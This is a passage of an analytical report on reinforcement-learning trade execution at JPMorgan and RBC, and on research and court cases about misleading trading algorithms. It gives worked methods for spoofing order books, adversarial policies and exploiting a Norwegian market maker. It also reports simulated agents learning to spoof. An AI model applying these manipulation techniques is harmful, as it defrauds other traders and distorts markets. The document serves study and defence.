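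Recorded market data have the same drawback for training as recorded traffic, in that the other participants don't react to the algorithm. A recording can show which waiting orders a large sale would have used up, but not how other traders would have responded. Cheridito and Weiss therefore built a simulated market. Some of its traders place random orders, others respond to imbalances in the order book, and one is buying or selling a large position. Their algorithm did better than standard execution strategies in this simulation, though none of the simulated traders was trying to mislead it.

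### What LOXM decided

Glukhov, one of the five JPMorgan developers, described LOXM at a conference in May 2018. According to Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM* (2018), the team confined the RL agent to placing limit orders. The agent chose each order's size, price and time in the book. It learned by sending orders to a simulated exchange, which estimated their market impact and returned a reward.

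Bacoyannis and colleagues do not name LOXM in their paper, but they describe the second generation of an RL system for the same task. A higher level of the software first works out a rough schedule for the parent order. The agent then tries to keep to that schedule while imitating the orders of other participants, because an order of unusual size or price could reveal the client's intentions.

Even this narrower task involves many decisions. A game of Go lasts about 200 moves, while an algorithm that reconsiders its position every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, each of which can involve several orders. The team divided the problem among several policies. Some learned to place orders that trade immediately, others to place orders that wait, and longer-term policies learned how to combine them.

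The developers also added constraints by hand, because an agent can't learn from a reward based on prices that a profitable action is forbidden. In a simulator, for instance, an order meant only to mislead other traders might be profitable even though it's illegal.

Average results are not the only thing clients care about, since a rare heavy loss can matter more to them than a small average gain. Bacoyannis and colleagues therefore describe an agent that maximises a "certainty equivalent" instead of the average reward:

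CE = U⁻¹(E[U(r)])

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, and the function U expresses the client's attitude to risk. If U is the square root, an even chance of 0 or 100 has an average of 50 but a certainty equivalent of 25, so the agent would prefer a guaranteed 30 to the gamble. This agent avoids the risks it met in training, but it would have no reason to avoid an attack that the simulator never included. The developers acknowledge that their simulator could not reproduce every property of a real market.

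JPMorgan went ahead with its planned worldwide rollout of LOXM at the end of 2017, according to FIA's *Exploring data with AI* (2018). Markets Media reported that JPMorgan restricted the agent's behaviour while it was learning and kept it within the bank's usual risk controls for electronic trading. Pulse relays the bank's claim that LOXM far outperformed existing manual and automated methods in trials. Glukhov, however, told the conference in 2018 that the prospects for deep learning in electronic trading were not yet clear. These accounts date from 2017 and 2018, so they do not show whether JPMorgan still uses LOXM.

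### The currency model that JPMorgan withdrew

JPMorgan later applied deep learning to currency trading with Deep Neural Network for Algo Execution (DNA), launched in April 2019. DNA combined the bank's existing currency algorithms into a single strategy, so clients no longer had to choose between them. The TRADE's *JP Morgan doubles down on machine learning for FX algorithms* quotes the bank as saying that DNA used simulated data to choose how to place orders, and RL to assess how well individual choices had performed. It is unclear from this explanation how much of DNA's behaviour came from RL.

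By November 2023, JPMorgan had phased out DNA. FX Markets' *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos* attributes this to the model's complexity and problems with interpreting data, and reports that the bank was turning to simpler models that it could explain more easily to clients. A blog post from that month, *ML in finance needs explainability or will fail*, takes this to mean that the model worked but was too hard to interpret. That may be right, but JPMorgan would have found it harder to give up a model that had clearly saved clients money.

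Glukhov had described the same difficulty with LOXM. The bank had to show clients and regulators that its algorithms wouldn't disrupt markets, and it couldn't simply tell them that the machine had learned to trade that way. Explanations also matter for security, because a bank that can't tell why its model bought at a bad price will struggle to distinguish bad luck from another trader's interference.

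### RBC's Aiden

RBC launched Aiden in October 2020, after several years of work by its investment bank and its research centre, Borealis AI. The first version aimed to match or beat the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) on US and Canadian shares. In November 2022, RBC launched Aiden Arrival, which aims at the arrival price (Crowdfund Insider, *RBC Capital Markets Introduces Aiden Arrival, the Second Algorithm on Aiden Platform*, 2022).

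RBC's technical account is more detailed than JPMorgan's. Aiden's network takes several hundred numbers as input. Most of the market inputs are hand-written summaries of the order book, such as recent price changes or an imbalance between buying and selling volume. Other inputs describe Aiden's own recent behaviour and how many shares it still has to trade. The network gives a probability to each of several levels of aggressiveness, from doing nothing or cancelling existing orders to trading immediately at the other side's price. Aiden picks a level at random according to these probabilities, and separate code turns that choice into a limit order.

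The reward depends on the difference between Aiden's prices and the market's VWAP, which nobody knows until the period ends. Aiden trains with PPO in a market simulated from historical data. RBC can also train several agents in the same simulated market, so that they compete and learn from one another. This gives each agent practice against capable rivals, but not against rivals whose goal is to make it trade badly.

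*Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) uses RL to set the schedule, with limited freedom to depart from a standard VWAP schedule, and leaves the limit price, order type and trading venue to other software. In LOXM, other software set the schedule and the learned agent decided how to place the orders. An attacker who could fool one of these policies about the best price might have no effect on the other.

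RBC's publicity also describes Aiden as learning from each of its actions in live trading. This may just mean that Aiden adapts during an order. Its network has a recurrent layer, a form of memory that carries information from one decision to the next, so its behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. The technical account describes training only in simulation, but if RBC also updates the weights using live trades, other traders could influence what Aiden learns as well as what it observes.

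When RBC launched Aiden, it said the VWAP algorithm had significantly reduced slippage in the US market and had adapted well to the turbulence of the COVID-19 pandemic. The bank's announcement, which Markets Media published as *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform* (2020), mentions a standardised evaluation but gives no results from it.

Aiden's expansion into Europe seems to have taken longer than planned. In 2021, an RBC executive said in the Markets Media article *RBC to Expand AI Based Electronic Trading Platform* that the European launch was only months away. Hilton's *RBC’s Aiden VWAP*, written for the bank some time after Aiden Arrival launched in 2022, presents the VWAP algorithm as newly available in the UK and Europe, with Aiden Arrival still to come there. The VWAP algorithm had more than 200 inputs, compared with over 300 for Aiden Arrival. *RBC eyes AI to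 bolster FX and rates algos* reports a plan to use the same technology for currencies and interest-rate products. RBC's undated *Artificial intelligence* page presents Aiden as the bank's AI trading platform.

Hilton writes that Aiden has discretion "within guardrails", but he does not list them. RBC also built a tool called Aiden Insights, which its staff use to explain the algorithm's decisions to clients as it trades. RBC calls the tool an initial version. JPMorgan gave up DNA partly because it lacked such explanations.

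### How common such algorithms are

The latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, published in October 2026, suggests that financial firms rarely let AI trade by itself. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), most of the detailed findings come from 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% of which had deployed AI agents. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), adds that only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents for tasks like executing trades or initiating payments.

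These figures are a poor guide to how many firms use RL for execution. A firm might not count an execution algorithm as an AI agent, and an asset manager that sends its orders to RBC could use Aiden without running any AI itself. The previous survey, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), broke down firms' AI uses by type of model. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, accounted for 32% of uses, and the report did not mention RL among the other notable types.

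Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups and their local affiliates in July and August 2026 and found that 30% were using AI agents, including for some trading-related work, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. The reported figures do not separate executing trades from researching them.

Reports from November 2026 also describe a cautious industry. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), summarises a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades on its own. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that human traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them in work for a while. Both reports are consistent with the use of LOXM and Aiden, because a person decides on the trade before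 either algorithm starts. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that two banks have a few named RL products, but not that RL is common in trading.

### What other traders can influence

An execution algorithm's private data are much harder to influence than its market data. The table shows how another trader could change each of the main inputs without breaking into the bank's computers.

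| What the algorithm observes | How another trader could change it |
|---|---|
| Prices and volumes in the order book | By placing or cancelling orders |
| Recent trades and price changes | By buying or selling |
| Its own orders' places in the queue | By trading with, or cancelling, the orders ahead of them |
| The quantity it still has to trade | Only by trading with it |
| The time left and the client's instructions | Not at all |

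A trader pays nothing to place an order until someone trades with it, so the order book is the cheapest input to influence. How much one trader can change it depends on the stock. An order for 1,000 shares may double the visible volume at the best price in a quiet market but barely change it in a busy one.

The attacker also has to recognise the victim's orders, but the order book doesn't show which program placed them, and an algorithm that blends in is harder to pick out. An attacker could become a client of the bank, send small orders to its algorithm and watch how it trades them in different conditions. This would provide the black-box access that attackers used against the simulated robots. It would cost money and leave a record with the bank, and the attacker could never collect the millions of trials used in those experiments.

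What a policy learned in training might also go out of date. Ernest Chan, who manages an investment fund, told FIA that markets differ from chess and Go because a trader who loses won't trade the same way next time. When other traders change their behavior, a tactic that worked before might fail, and a frozen policy can't adapt in response.

### How far an attack could go

The client's instructions put a limit on the damage. The algorithm can't buy a different stock or exceed the client's quantity, whatever it observes. If the client has also set a maximum price L, and would otherwise have bought V shares at an average price p, then the most it can overpay is

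V × (L − p)

For 100,000 shares at $50.00 and a maximum of $50.25, this comes to $25,000, or 0.5% of the purchase. A tight limit creates another risk that the formula doesn't cover. If an attacker pushes the price above L, the order stops trading, and the client may have to pay more later.

Most parent orders last minutes or hours, so an attacker has little time to spot one and respond. But as the deadline approaches, an algorithm with many shares left to trade has to accept worse prices. A trader who has noticed a persistent buyer could raise their asking price and wait.

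Measuring an algorithm against VWAP can completely hide an attack. Suppose a stock's VWAP would have been $50.00 and the algorithm would have paid $50.01. Another trader raises the price of every trade by 20 cents, so the VWAP becomes $50.20 and the algorithm pays $50.21. Its slippage against VWAP is still 1 cent, although the client has paid 20 cents more per share. Rewarding an agent for beating VWAP therefore doesn't train it to avoid this, and a report based on VWAP would not reveal it. Slippage against the arrival price would include the extra cost, mixed in with ordinary price movements.

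Small losses could add up if an attacker repeated the trick. A loss of 0.01% would be almost impossible to notice in a single order, but over $10 billion of orders it would cost clients $1 million. The attacker would receive only part of that, because others would also sell to the algorithm at the higher price.

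## Experiments that fool trading models by placing orders

In the first of the two main experiments on misleading trading software with orders, researchers attacked price predictors they had built themselves. In the second, they attacked automated traders in a simulated market. Only the traders in the second experiment had learned by deep RL, and neither experiment involved LOXM or Aiden.

### A price forecast built from the order book

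Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, trained models to forecast the prices of Ford, General Electric and Nvidia shares. They used supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers. The data covered the first hour of Nasdaq trading each day in September and October 2019, and included the ten best bids and ten best asks every hundredth of a second.

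The team reduced each snapshot of the order book to a single number, the size-weighted average (SWA):

SWA = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the number of shares waiting at price pᵢ, and the sums cover all twenty prices. Each model received one minute of these averages, or 6,000 numbers, and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The three outcomes were roughly equally common, so a random guess would be right 33.3% of the time.

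For each stock, Goldblum and colleagues trained a linear model, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a plain neural network, and an LSTM, a network that processes a series in order and retains information from earlier steps. On days not used for training, the models were right between 34.2% and 37.1% of the time. The researchers chose simple models as a test bed and don't claim that these models match the ones trading firms use. They add that even profitable price models usually beat such baselines by only a few percentage points.

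### Moving an average without trading

Suppose the order book contains only these orders:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.02 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.01 | 500 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 400 |
| Buy | $9.98 | 600 |

The orders are worth $19,999 in total and cover 2,000 shares, so the SWA is $9.9995. An attacker then offers to sell another 500 shares at $10.02. The orders are now worth $25,009 and cover 2,500 shares, so the SWA rises to $10.0036, even though nobody has traded and the mid-price is still $10.00.

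In general, adding q shares at price p to a book of Q shares changes the average by

q(p − SWA) / (Q + q)

Here, an extra sell order raises the average because its price is above the average, even though an extra sell order normally suggests more supply and therefore a lower price. An extra order to buy 500 shares at $9.98 would lower the average to $9.9956.

An order also stays in the book after the attacker places it. The team's simulation counts it in every later snapshot that includes its price, until any trade takes place at that price, and then treats the whole order as filled. If the attacker places an order at $10.02 at second 10 and the next trade at that price comes at second 40, the order affects 30 seconds of the victim's data. A real exchange would fill older orders at $10.02 first, so the attacker's order might last longer than it does in the simulation.

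### Chosen orders compared with random ones

The attacker could add only whole shares, and only at the ten best prices on each side. It looked for orders that solved

max L(f(SWA(x + δ)), y), subject to C ≤ $100,000

Here x is the recorded order book, δ is the attacker's orders waiting in it, f is the victim's model and y is the correct answer. L measures the model's error, and C is the money the attacker would need if every order filled. The search increased the orders step by step in the direction that raised L, and stopped when the model gave a wrong answer or the orders reached the limit.

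| Stock and model | Normal accuracy | With random orders | With chosen orders | Average capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford, MLP | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| General Electric, linear | 36.4% | 35.0% | 19.5% | $34,513 |
| General Electric, MLP | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
| General Electric, LSTM | 35.7% | 33.0% | 20.6% | $12,580 |
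| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, MLP | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

The random orders, with a budget of more than $2 million, never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 3.5 percentage points. The orders chosen to exploit the models' weaknesses did far more damage with much less money. For Ford and General Electric stock, the attacker's orders made up at most 0.6% of the shares in the order book.

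The last column shows how much money the attacker must have available, not how much it loses. The attacker's wealth changed by less than $1 on average, because few of its orders filled within the minute and prices rose about as often as they fell. That average excludes fees, and individual attempts may still have had large gains or losses.

The attack nearly failed on Nvidia. Its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and its trading volume was about a fifth of Ford's. Each extra share therefore used more of the budget and moved the average in a larger step. Against the Nvidia LSTM, the chosen orders did barely better than random ones. The $5,327 in that row averages only the few attacks that worked, so it doesn't show that Nvidia was the cheapest target.

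Goldblum and colleagues say that nobody could carry out this version of the attack. The attacker would have to know the right answer, the victim's weights, and everything that will happen in the order book during the minute. This version is close to a direct attack, even though the attacker can only place orders.

### One sequence of orders for any minute

The team therefore designed a second attack that needs no knowledge of the future. They looked for a single sequence of orders that would push a model towards a chosen prediction, such as "fall", across many minutes of past trading. The sequence sets how many shares to offer, when to offer them, and how many price levels from the best price to place them. The attacker prepares the sequence on its own model and uses it on someone else's.

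The table shows how often this worked on new data for Ford. The attacker's orders made up between 0.8% and 1.1% of the book.

| Victim | Orders designed on the linear model | Orders designed on the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| MLP | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The LSTM had resisted the first attack better than the MLP, but it was the easiest model to fool with orders designed on a different model. Goldblum and colleagues suspect gradient masking, meaning the slopes the first attack followed were a poor guide to the LSTM's weaknesses. The orders designed on a different model don't depend on those slopes. A trading firm that tested its LSTM only with the first attack could have mistaken it for a robust model.

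These percentages cover only cases that the model predicted correctly before the attack and where the correct outcome was not the attacker's target. The models were right only a little more than a third of the time. If the LSTM was about equally accurate on all three outcomes, a 40.5% success rate means that the attack spoiled its predictions in about 15% of all cases where the correct outcome was not the target.

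To make the model forecast a fall, the attacker places sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders. The paper explains this in two ways: either the orders imitate downward momentum, or they create a temporary peak or trough in the SWA, which the model expects to return to normal. The second explanation fits the arithmetic better, because sell orders raise the SWA. The sequence therefore ends with an unusually high SWA, and a model that expects a return to normal would predict a fall.

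The test was still easier than a real attack. The attack started exactly when the victim's minute of data started, which an outsider could not know. The victims made forecasts but no trades, so the experiment cannot show how much money anyone would have lost. Most importantly, the other traders' orders came from a recording, so those traders could not respond to the attacker's orders.

Real traders could reverse the effect by reacting to the order. In the example above, the attacker's sell order raised the average by 0.41 cents. If other traders took the order as a sign of heavy selling and lowered all their prices by one cent, and the attacker lowered its order by the same amount, the average would drop to $9.9936, below where it started.

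### An adversarial policy in a market that responds

*Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (Ataiefard and Hemmati, 2023) used a simulated market called ABIDES, in which other traders respond to orders. Some of these traders place random orders, others follow price trends, and one is a market maker, which continuously offers to buy and sell. The victim and the attacker could each place orders every 20 milliseconds during a trading day from 9:30 to 4:00.

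The experiments tested attacks on three deep RL traders. The first was a basic design with one network. The second, an "ensemble", chose among policies trained with three different algorithms. The third came from an industrial partner, and its details are confidential. Each trader observed its cash and shares, the ten best prices and volumes on each side of the order book, and three standard indicators of price trends. At each step, the first two traders received a reward equal to the change in their portfolio's value.

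The attacker learned by RL against a finished victim, following the method that Gleave's team had used on simulated robots. Its reward had one part based on its own cash and shares, and another that measured how far its orders shifted the victim's policy:

|π(a | S) − π(â | Ŝ)|

S and a are the market state and the victim's action without the attacker's order, Ŝ and â are the state and action with the order, and π is the probability the victim's network gives to the action. The researchers ran 50 trading days for each victim in each of three simulated markets. The ranges below show how the averages varied between markets.

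| Victim | Reward without attack | Reward under attack | Fall in the victim's cumulative returns | Attacker's loss, as a share of its budget | Share of victim's loss from trading with the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.32 to 0.54 | −1.15 to −0.48 | 83% to 95% | 14% to 20% | 12% to 18% |
| Ensemble | 0.61 to 0.73 | −0.98 to −0.05 | 74% to 75% | 21% to 29% | 14% to 15% |
| Industrial | 0.60 to 0.92 | −1.09 to −0.29 | 64% to 71% | 38% to 43% | 10% to 14% |

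Across all nine combinations, the average reward fell from 0.623 to −0.711. The better traders lost less, and attacking them cost more.

The paper's abstract has larger figures, including a 139.4% fall in the basic trader's profits, which measures the effect on single steps in the best of the 50 episodes. The cumulative figures in the table are a better guide to a whole day, but they are hard to reconcile with the rewards. If a trader's reward is the change in its wealth, a negative average means it lost money, but a fall in returns of less than 100% would mean it still made a profit.

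Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude from the last column that the attacker won mostly by showing the victim unfamiliar order books. They may be right, but a simpler possibility is that the attacker pushed the price down. A trader with as much money as the victim can do that, and it hurts anyone who holds the shares, however well their policy works. Those losses would also not count as losses from direct trades with the attacker.

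Gleave and colleagues compared their attackers with opponents that moved at random, and they also hid the attacker's movements from the victim. Ataiefard and Hemmati do not report testing an attacker that trades at random or a victim that cannot see the attacker's orders. Without these tests, it is unclear how much of the damage came from deception.

### What the attacker could see, and what it lost

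Ataiefard and Hemmati call their attack gray-box because the attacker doesn't know the victim's code, weights or training algorithm. But they give the attacker the victim's inputs, policy output and profit from each action. Computing the attacker's reward also requires the victim's response both with and without the attacker's order. An outsider at an exchange couldn't get both responses, though someone with a copy of the victim could.

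The paper says that a trader's actions are public on many platforms. However, *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) points out that nobody can link even two orders to the same person using public market data. Even an attacker who identified the victim's orders would not see the probabilities behind them.

Traders are less anonymous in some markets. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) compares shares with options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. In a rarely traded option, an agent's order may be the only one on display, so a rival could learn the agent's rules from its orders and trade against it. The paper recommends that agents vary the timing and size of their orders to make this harder.

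*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) considers an attack on options-trading agents that run on language models. The attacker induces the agent to place an order and then takes the other side of it, so the agent's loss can become the attacker's gain. In the ABIDES experiment, by contrast, the attacker harmed the trading model but also lost 14% to 43% of its own budget, and other traders presumably collected much of what they both lost.

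Even as sabotage, the attack may cost more than the harm it does. Ataiefard and Hemmati argue that it is cheap because the attacker lost a smaller percentage than the victim, but the victim's percentage is of its returns and the attacker's is of its whole budget. Suppose both start with $100,000 and the victim would normally earn $2,000. If "returns" means profit, cutting them by 80% costs the victim $1,600, while an attacker that loses 16% of its budget loses $16,000, or $10 for every dollar of harm. A competitor might still accept that loss to ruin a rival's reputation.

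### Traders that learn to profit from false orders

An attacker that learns to make money for itself doesn't need to know who its victims are. Byrd placed a trader in ABIDES and rewarded it for profit, minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. The other traders included ten fast ones that predict prices from imbalances in the order book. Byrd's trader used Q-learning, an older form of RL, with a simple list of market conditions instead of a deep network.

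A restricted version could only buy, sell or wait, and the variant Byrd chose to continue with earned about $405 a day. The full version could also place buy orders slightly below the current price and cancel them. It discovered spoofing, which is placing orders one intends to cancel to give a false picture of supply or demand. The hand-written version of this strategy buys some shares, places buy orders to suggest high demand, waits for other traders to raise the price, then sells the shares and cancels the orders. The learned version averaged $120,997 a day with its most profitable order size.

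Byrd's trader made most of its profit from traders that watched the order book. Traders that valued the stock without using the book gained slightly, so ignoring it was an effective defence, though this also means losing any genuine information in the book. The victims followed hand-written rules, so the experiment is weak evidence about deep RL traders. Byrd's trader also had a large speed advantage, because its messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the fast traders' messages took at least 21 microseconds.

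The spoofing trader occasionally suffered catastrophic losses. Byrd suggests these happened when someone filled the orders it had meant to cancel. The attacker in Goldblum's experiment would face the same risk, although the average cost of under $1 makes it easy to overlook.

Byrd then tried to stop the trader from learning to spoof. A neural network scored its last 20 order actions for their resemblance to spoofing, from 0 to 1, and the reward for a profitable sale became

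r′ = r × (1 − score)

The trader still earned about $20,000 a day, and its average score fell from 0.755 to 0.072. This helps a firm prevent its own software from placing deceptive orders, but it doesn't protect the firm from other traders' software.

A more recent experiment used deep RL but had no learned victim. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent in a simulated market where each trade of v shares moves the price permanently by

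θ · |v|^0.1

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. This rule makes small trades disproportionately powerful. Sixteen purchases of one share each raise the price by 16θ, but a single sale of 16 shares lowers it by only 1.3θ. A trader can therefore push the price up in small steps and sell in larger ones, though it also pays an extra cost that grows with the size of each trade.

The agent started and finished with no shares, so it could profit only from the way its trades moved the price. It found profitable strategies without being given the formula for this effect, even with limited data. When prices were moderately volatile, it did better than a conventional method that was given the right formula but had to estimate its parameters. At high volatility, neither method worked. The market in these experiments is an equation that does not react to signs of manipulation, so the results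 are better evidence of what RL can discover in an exploitable market than of whether a real market is exploitable.

### How much control an order gives

Goldblum and colleagues regard trading as an unusually easy setting for an attacker, who is "blessed with the ability to directly control the input signal". An order for 500 shares reaches every trader's software as exactly 500 shares, whereas the effect of a sticker on a stop sign depends on light, distance and camera angle. Gleave and colleagues had used trading to make the opposite point, that a trader cannot edit anyone else's orders.

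Both descriptions are accurate, since one concerns how precisely a change arrives and the other which changes are possible. The limits probably matter more to a real attacker. By the formula given earlier, an order equal to 1% of the book at a price five cents above the average moves the SWA by only about 0.05 cents. A bigger change needs more capital and puts more of it at risk, and no amount of capital can push the average beyond the range of prices in the book. Goldblum's results show that a very small change can be enough to fool a model, but only against models that were barely better than guessing.

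Evidence from a real exchange suggests how an attacker would have to balance influence and risk. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) used bitcoin and ether orders on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to train a neural network to predict how the price would move in the second after each order. The network predicted that large buy orders close to the best price would push the price up and large sell orders would push it down. The predicted fall after a sell order is the opposite of the order's mechanical effect on the SWA, which supports the worry that other traders' reactions could undo Goldblum's attack.

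An order close to the best price has more influence, but someone is also more likely to fill it. For each order, Fabre and Challet estimated whether a trader with a small genuine order on the other side could have expected to gain by placing it as a fake. In outline, the calculation is

expected gain = benefit to the genuine order − (chance that the fake order fills × loss from reversing it)

Over four days in December, 31% of about 8.6 million large bitcoin orders (those of at least $4,500) passed this test. On average, these orders were nearly twice as far from the best price as other large orders, and none was at the best price. The 31% is an estimate of how many orders could have worked as fakes, not of how many were fakes. The estimate also depends on the network having learned what orders cause. A trader may place a large buy order because they expect a price rise that would have happened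 without it.

The two researchers also found that orders for bitcoin had a clearer effect on the predicted price of ether than orders for ether had on the predicted price of bitcoin. An attacker might therefore place fake orders in one market and profit in another, which would be harder to detect. Their program can assess an order in under 100 microseconds, so an exchange could use it to flag suspicious orders as they arrive.

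### Training a market maker against a hostile market

Adversarial training is the obvious defence for a trading policy, and researchers have tried it most fully on market makers. A market maker profits by buying at its bid and selling at its slightly higher ask. But if it builds up a large inventory of shares and the price falls before it can sell them, it may lose more than it has earned from the spread.

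Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, began with a standard mathematical model of this business. The price Z changes at each step by

Zₙ₊₁ = Zₙ + bΔt + σWₙ

where b is the drift, σ is the volatility and Wₙ is a random shock. Other traders accept the market maker's quote at the rate

λ = A · e^(−kδ)

where δ is the distance between the quote and the price. A sets how often traders arrive, and k sets how quickly they lose interest as the quote gets worse. With A = 140 and k = 1.5, doubling δ from 0.5 to 1 reduces the rate from about 66 trades per session to 31.

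Ordinary training keeps b, A and k fixed. A second method picks them at random for each session. In a third, an adversary trained by RL chooses them at every step, within the same ranges, and gains whatever the market maker loses. It also observes the market maker's inventory. When the adversary controlled only the drift, it learned to push the price down whenever the market maker held shares, and up whenever the market maker had sold shares it didn't own.

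Spooner and Savani tested every market maker in the fixed market. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average final wealth divided by its standard deviation, so a higher value means steadier profits.

| Training | Final wealth | Sharpe ratio | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed market | 67.0 ± 12.0 | 5.57 | 1.42 |
| Random markets | 66.7 ± 11.8 | 5.65 | 1.36 |
| Adversary | 65.1 ± 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.44 |
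| Random markets, with a penalty for inventory | 64.0 ± 6.7 | 9.54 | 1.60 |

Training against the adversary lowered average wealth by about 3% and reduced its variation by 44%, but a hand-written penalty for holding inventory did almost as well without an adversary. The main advantage of adversarial training was that the market maker became more cautious without charging its customers a wider spread. An adversary that could change only A or only k gave no improvement, because it just made trades rarer.

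These policies were simple mathematical functions, not deep networks. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, repeated the idea with small neural networks and a more realistic market, in which trades come in bursts and each one moves the price. Measured by average result in the worst 10% of sessions, the older kind of adversarial training beat training in random markets in only 9 of 19 test markets. But their adversary chose its settings once per episode, whereas Spooner and Savani's could change them at every step.

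Yang and Xu then gave the market maker an LSTM and let the adversary control the bursts and the price impact as well. This version beat the older adversarial method in all 19 markets and random training in 18. They did not test an LSTM trained in random markets, so it is unclear which change caused the improvement. *Robust Market Making* (2025) studies another extension, in which the market maker can refuse to quote a price when conditions look bad.

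None of these results shows that adversarial training would stop the attacks on Goldblum's predictors. In the experiments by Spooner and Savani and by Yang and Xu, the adversary changes the market's parameters and places no orders. The market maker observes only the time and its own inventory, so a false order could not mislead it. A test would need a market maker that reads the order book and an adversary that has to pay when somebody fills its orders.

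## Traders who manipulated algorithms in real markets

People have misled trading software on real exchanges as well as in simulations. In the best-documented cases, the software followed simple rules that outsiders could work out by watching it or trading with it, and there is no sign that any of it was trained with RL. Several of these cases went to court, where judges had to decide when exploiting an algorithm becomes a crime.

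### A robot that raised its price after every purchase

In late 2007 and early 2008, two Norwegian day traders who didn't know each other, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, noticed that some quotes on the Oslo stock exchange moved automatically after each trade. The quotes came from Timber Hill, a unit of the US company Interactive Brokers, whose program acted as market maker in some rarely traded shares. Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett) describes the case in its judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012).

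The program's weakness was that it moved both its bid and its ask after each trade, however small. Each trader first bought a large block of shares from it, then made several small purchases that each raised its prices further. Once its bid was high enough, he sold all the shares back to it.

Suppose the program bids 99 kroner, asks 101, and moves both prices by 1 krone after every trade. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then 10 shares each at 102, 103, 104 and 105. The program now bids 104. The trader sells it 1,000 shares at 104 and the other 40 at 103, for a profit of 2,980 kroner. Ignoring the small purchases, the profit on a block of Q shares is

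Q × (kd − s)

where k is the number of purchases, d is the price change after each one and s is the spread. In the example this is 1,000 × (5 × 1 − 2), or 3,000 kroner, and the small purchases lose 20. The agent that Tsaknaki's team trained in simulation exploited a similar rule, under which many small purchases raised the price more than one large sale lowered it.

The two men also used the scheme in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. The scheme worked because few other people traded these shares and the two men usually finished within minutes, before anyone could interfere. They could also practice inexpensively. Larsen told a newspaper that the system was "fairly obvious" after a few trades against it, according to Information Age. After each completed trade, they could confirm that the counterparty was Timber Hill, which they could not have done on an anonymous exchange.

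Veiby made 243,000 kroner (about $45,000) in 42 instances and Larsen made 156,442 kroner (about $29,000) in 30, before brokers' fees. They occasionally lost money. The exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms, and on March 14, 2008 the exchange briefly halted trading in one of the shares. Its staff examined well over 100 suspicious cases, according to *Robotsaken* (Kjøde, 2010), a presentation by an official at Norway's financial regulator.

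### Why the Norwegian judges disagreed

In 2010, the Oslo District Court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and confiscated 165,000 kroner from him. It gave Larsen a suspended sentence of 90 days and confiscated 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011. The prosecution took the case to the Supreme Court, which upheld the acquittal by three votes to two in May 2012.

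All five judges agreed that the trading fitted the law's definition of manipulation. Larsen and Veiby made their small purchases to create a price swing, whereas other speculators try to profit from swings. The trades were real and the men could lose money on them, but the judges did not consider that a defence. It also did not matter that the false prices lasted only minutes, since the EU's highest court had ruled in 2011 that a single second could be enough.

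The majority acquitted them anyway, with some doubt, under an unwritten exception in Norwegian criminal law for conduct that fits a statute's wording but that lawmakers did not mean to punish. Expert witnesses had testified that the market accepted this kind of trading. The men were small traders who had acted openly and done little damage to the wider market. They had even made the market more efficient, since Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices after every trade. The majority added that a firm may reasonably choose a cheap, imperfect program and accept that others will sometimes profit from it. The judges were reluctant to make it a crime for investors to adapt to such a program.

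The two dissenting judges thought the traders should have reported the flaw to the regulator instead of exploiting it for months. They also rejected the comparison with outwitting a bad human trader. A person who kept losing money this way would soon notice and stop, whereas the program continued until someone at Timber Hill intervened. A frozen RL policy would also keep making the same losing trades until someone intervened.

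The public largely sided with the traders. AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, a reprinted Financial Times report, describes them as Robin Hood figures to Norway's trading community. In Knudsen's *Robotsaken* (2012), the prosecutor asked whether people were now free to manipulate the market when the other party was a robot. He answered that it would depend on the facts of each case, which seems right for so narrow a decision.

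### Sarao and the flash crash

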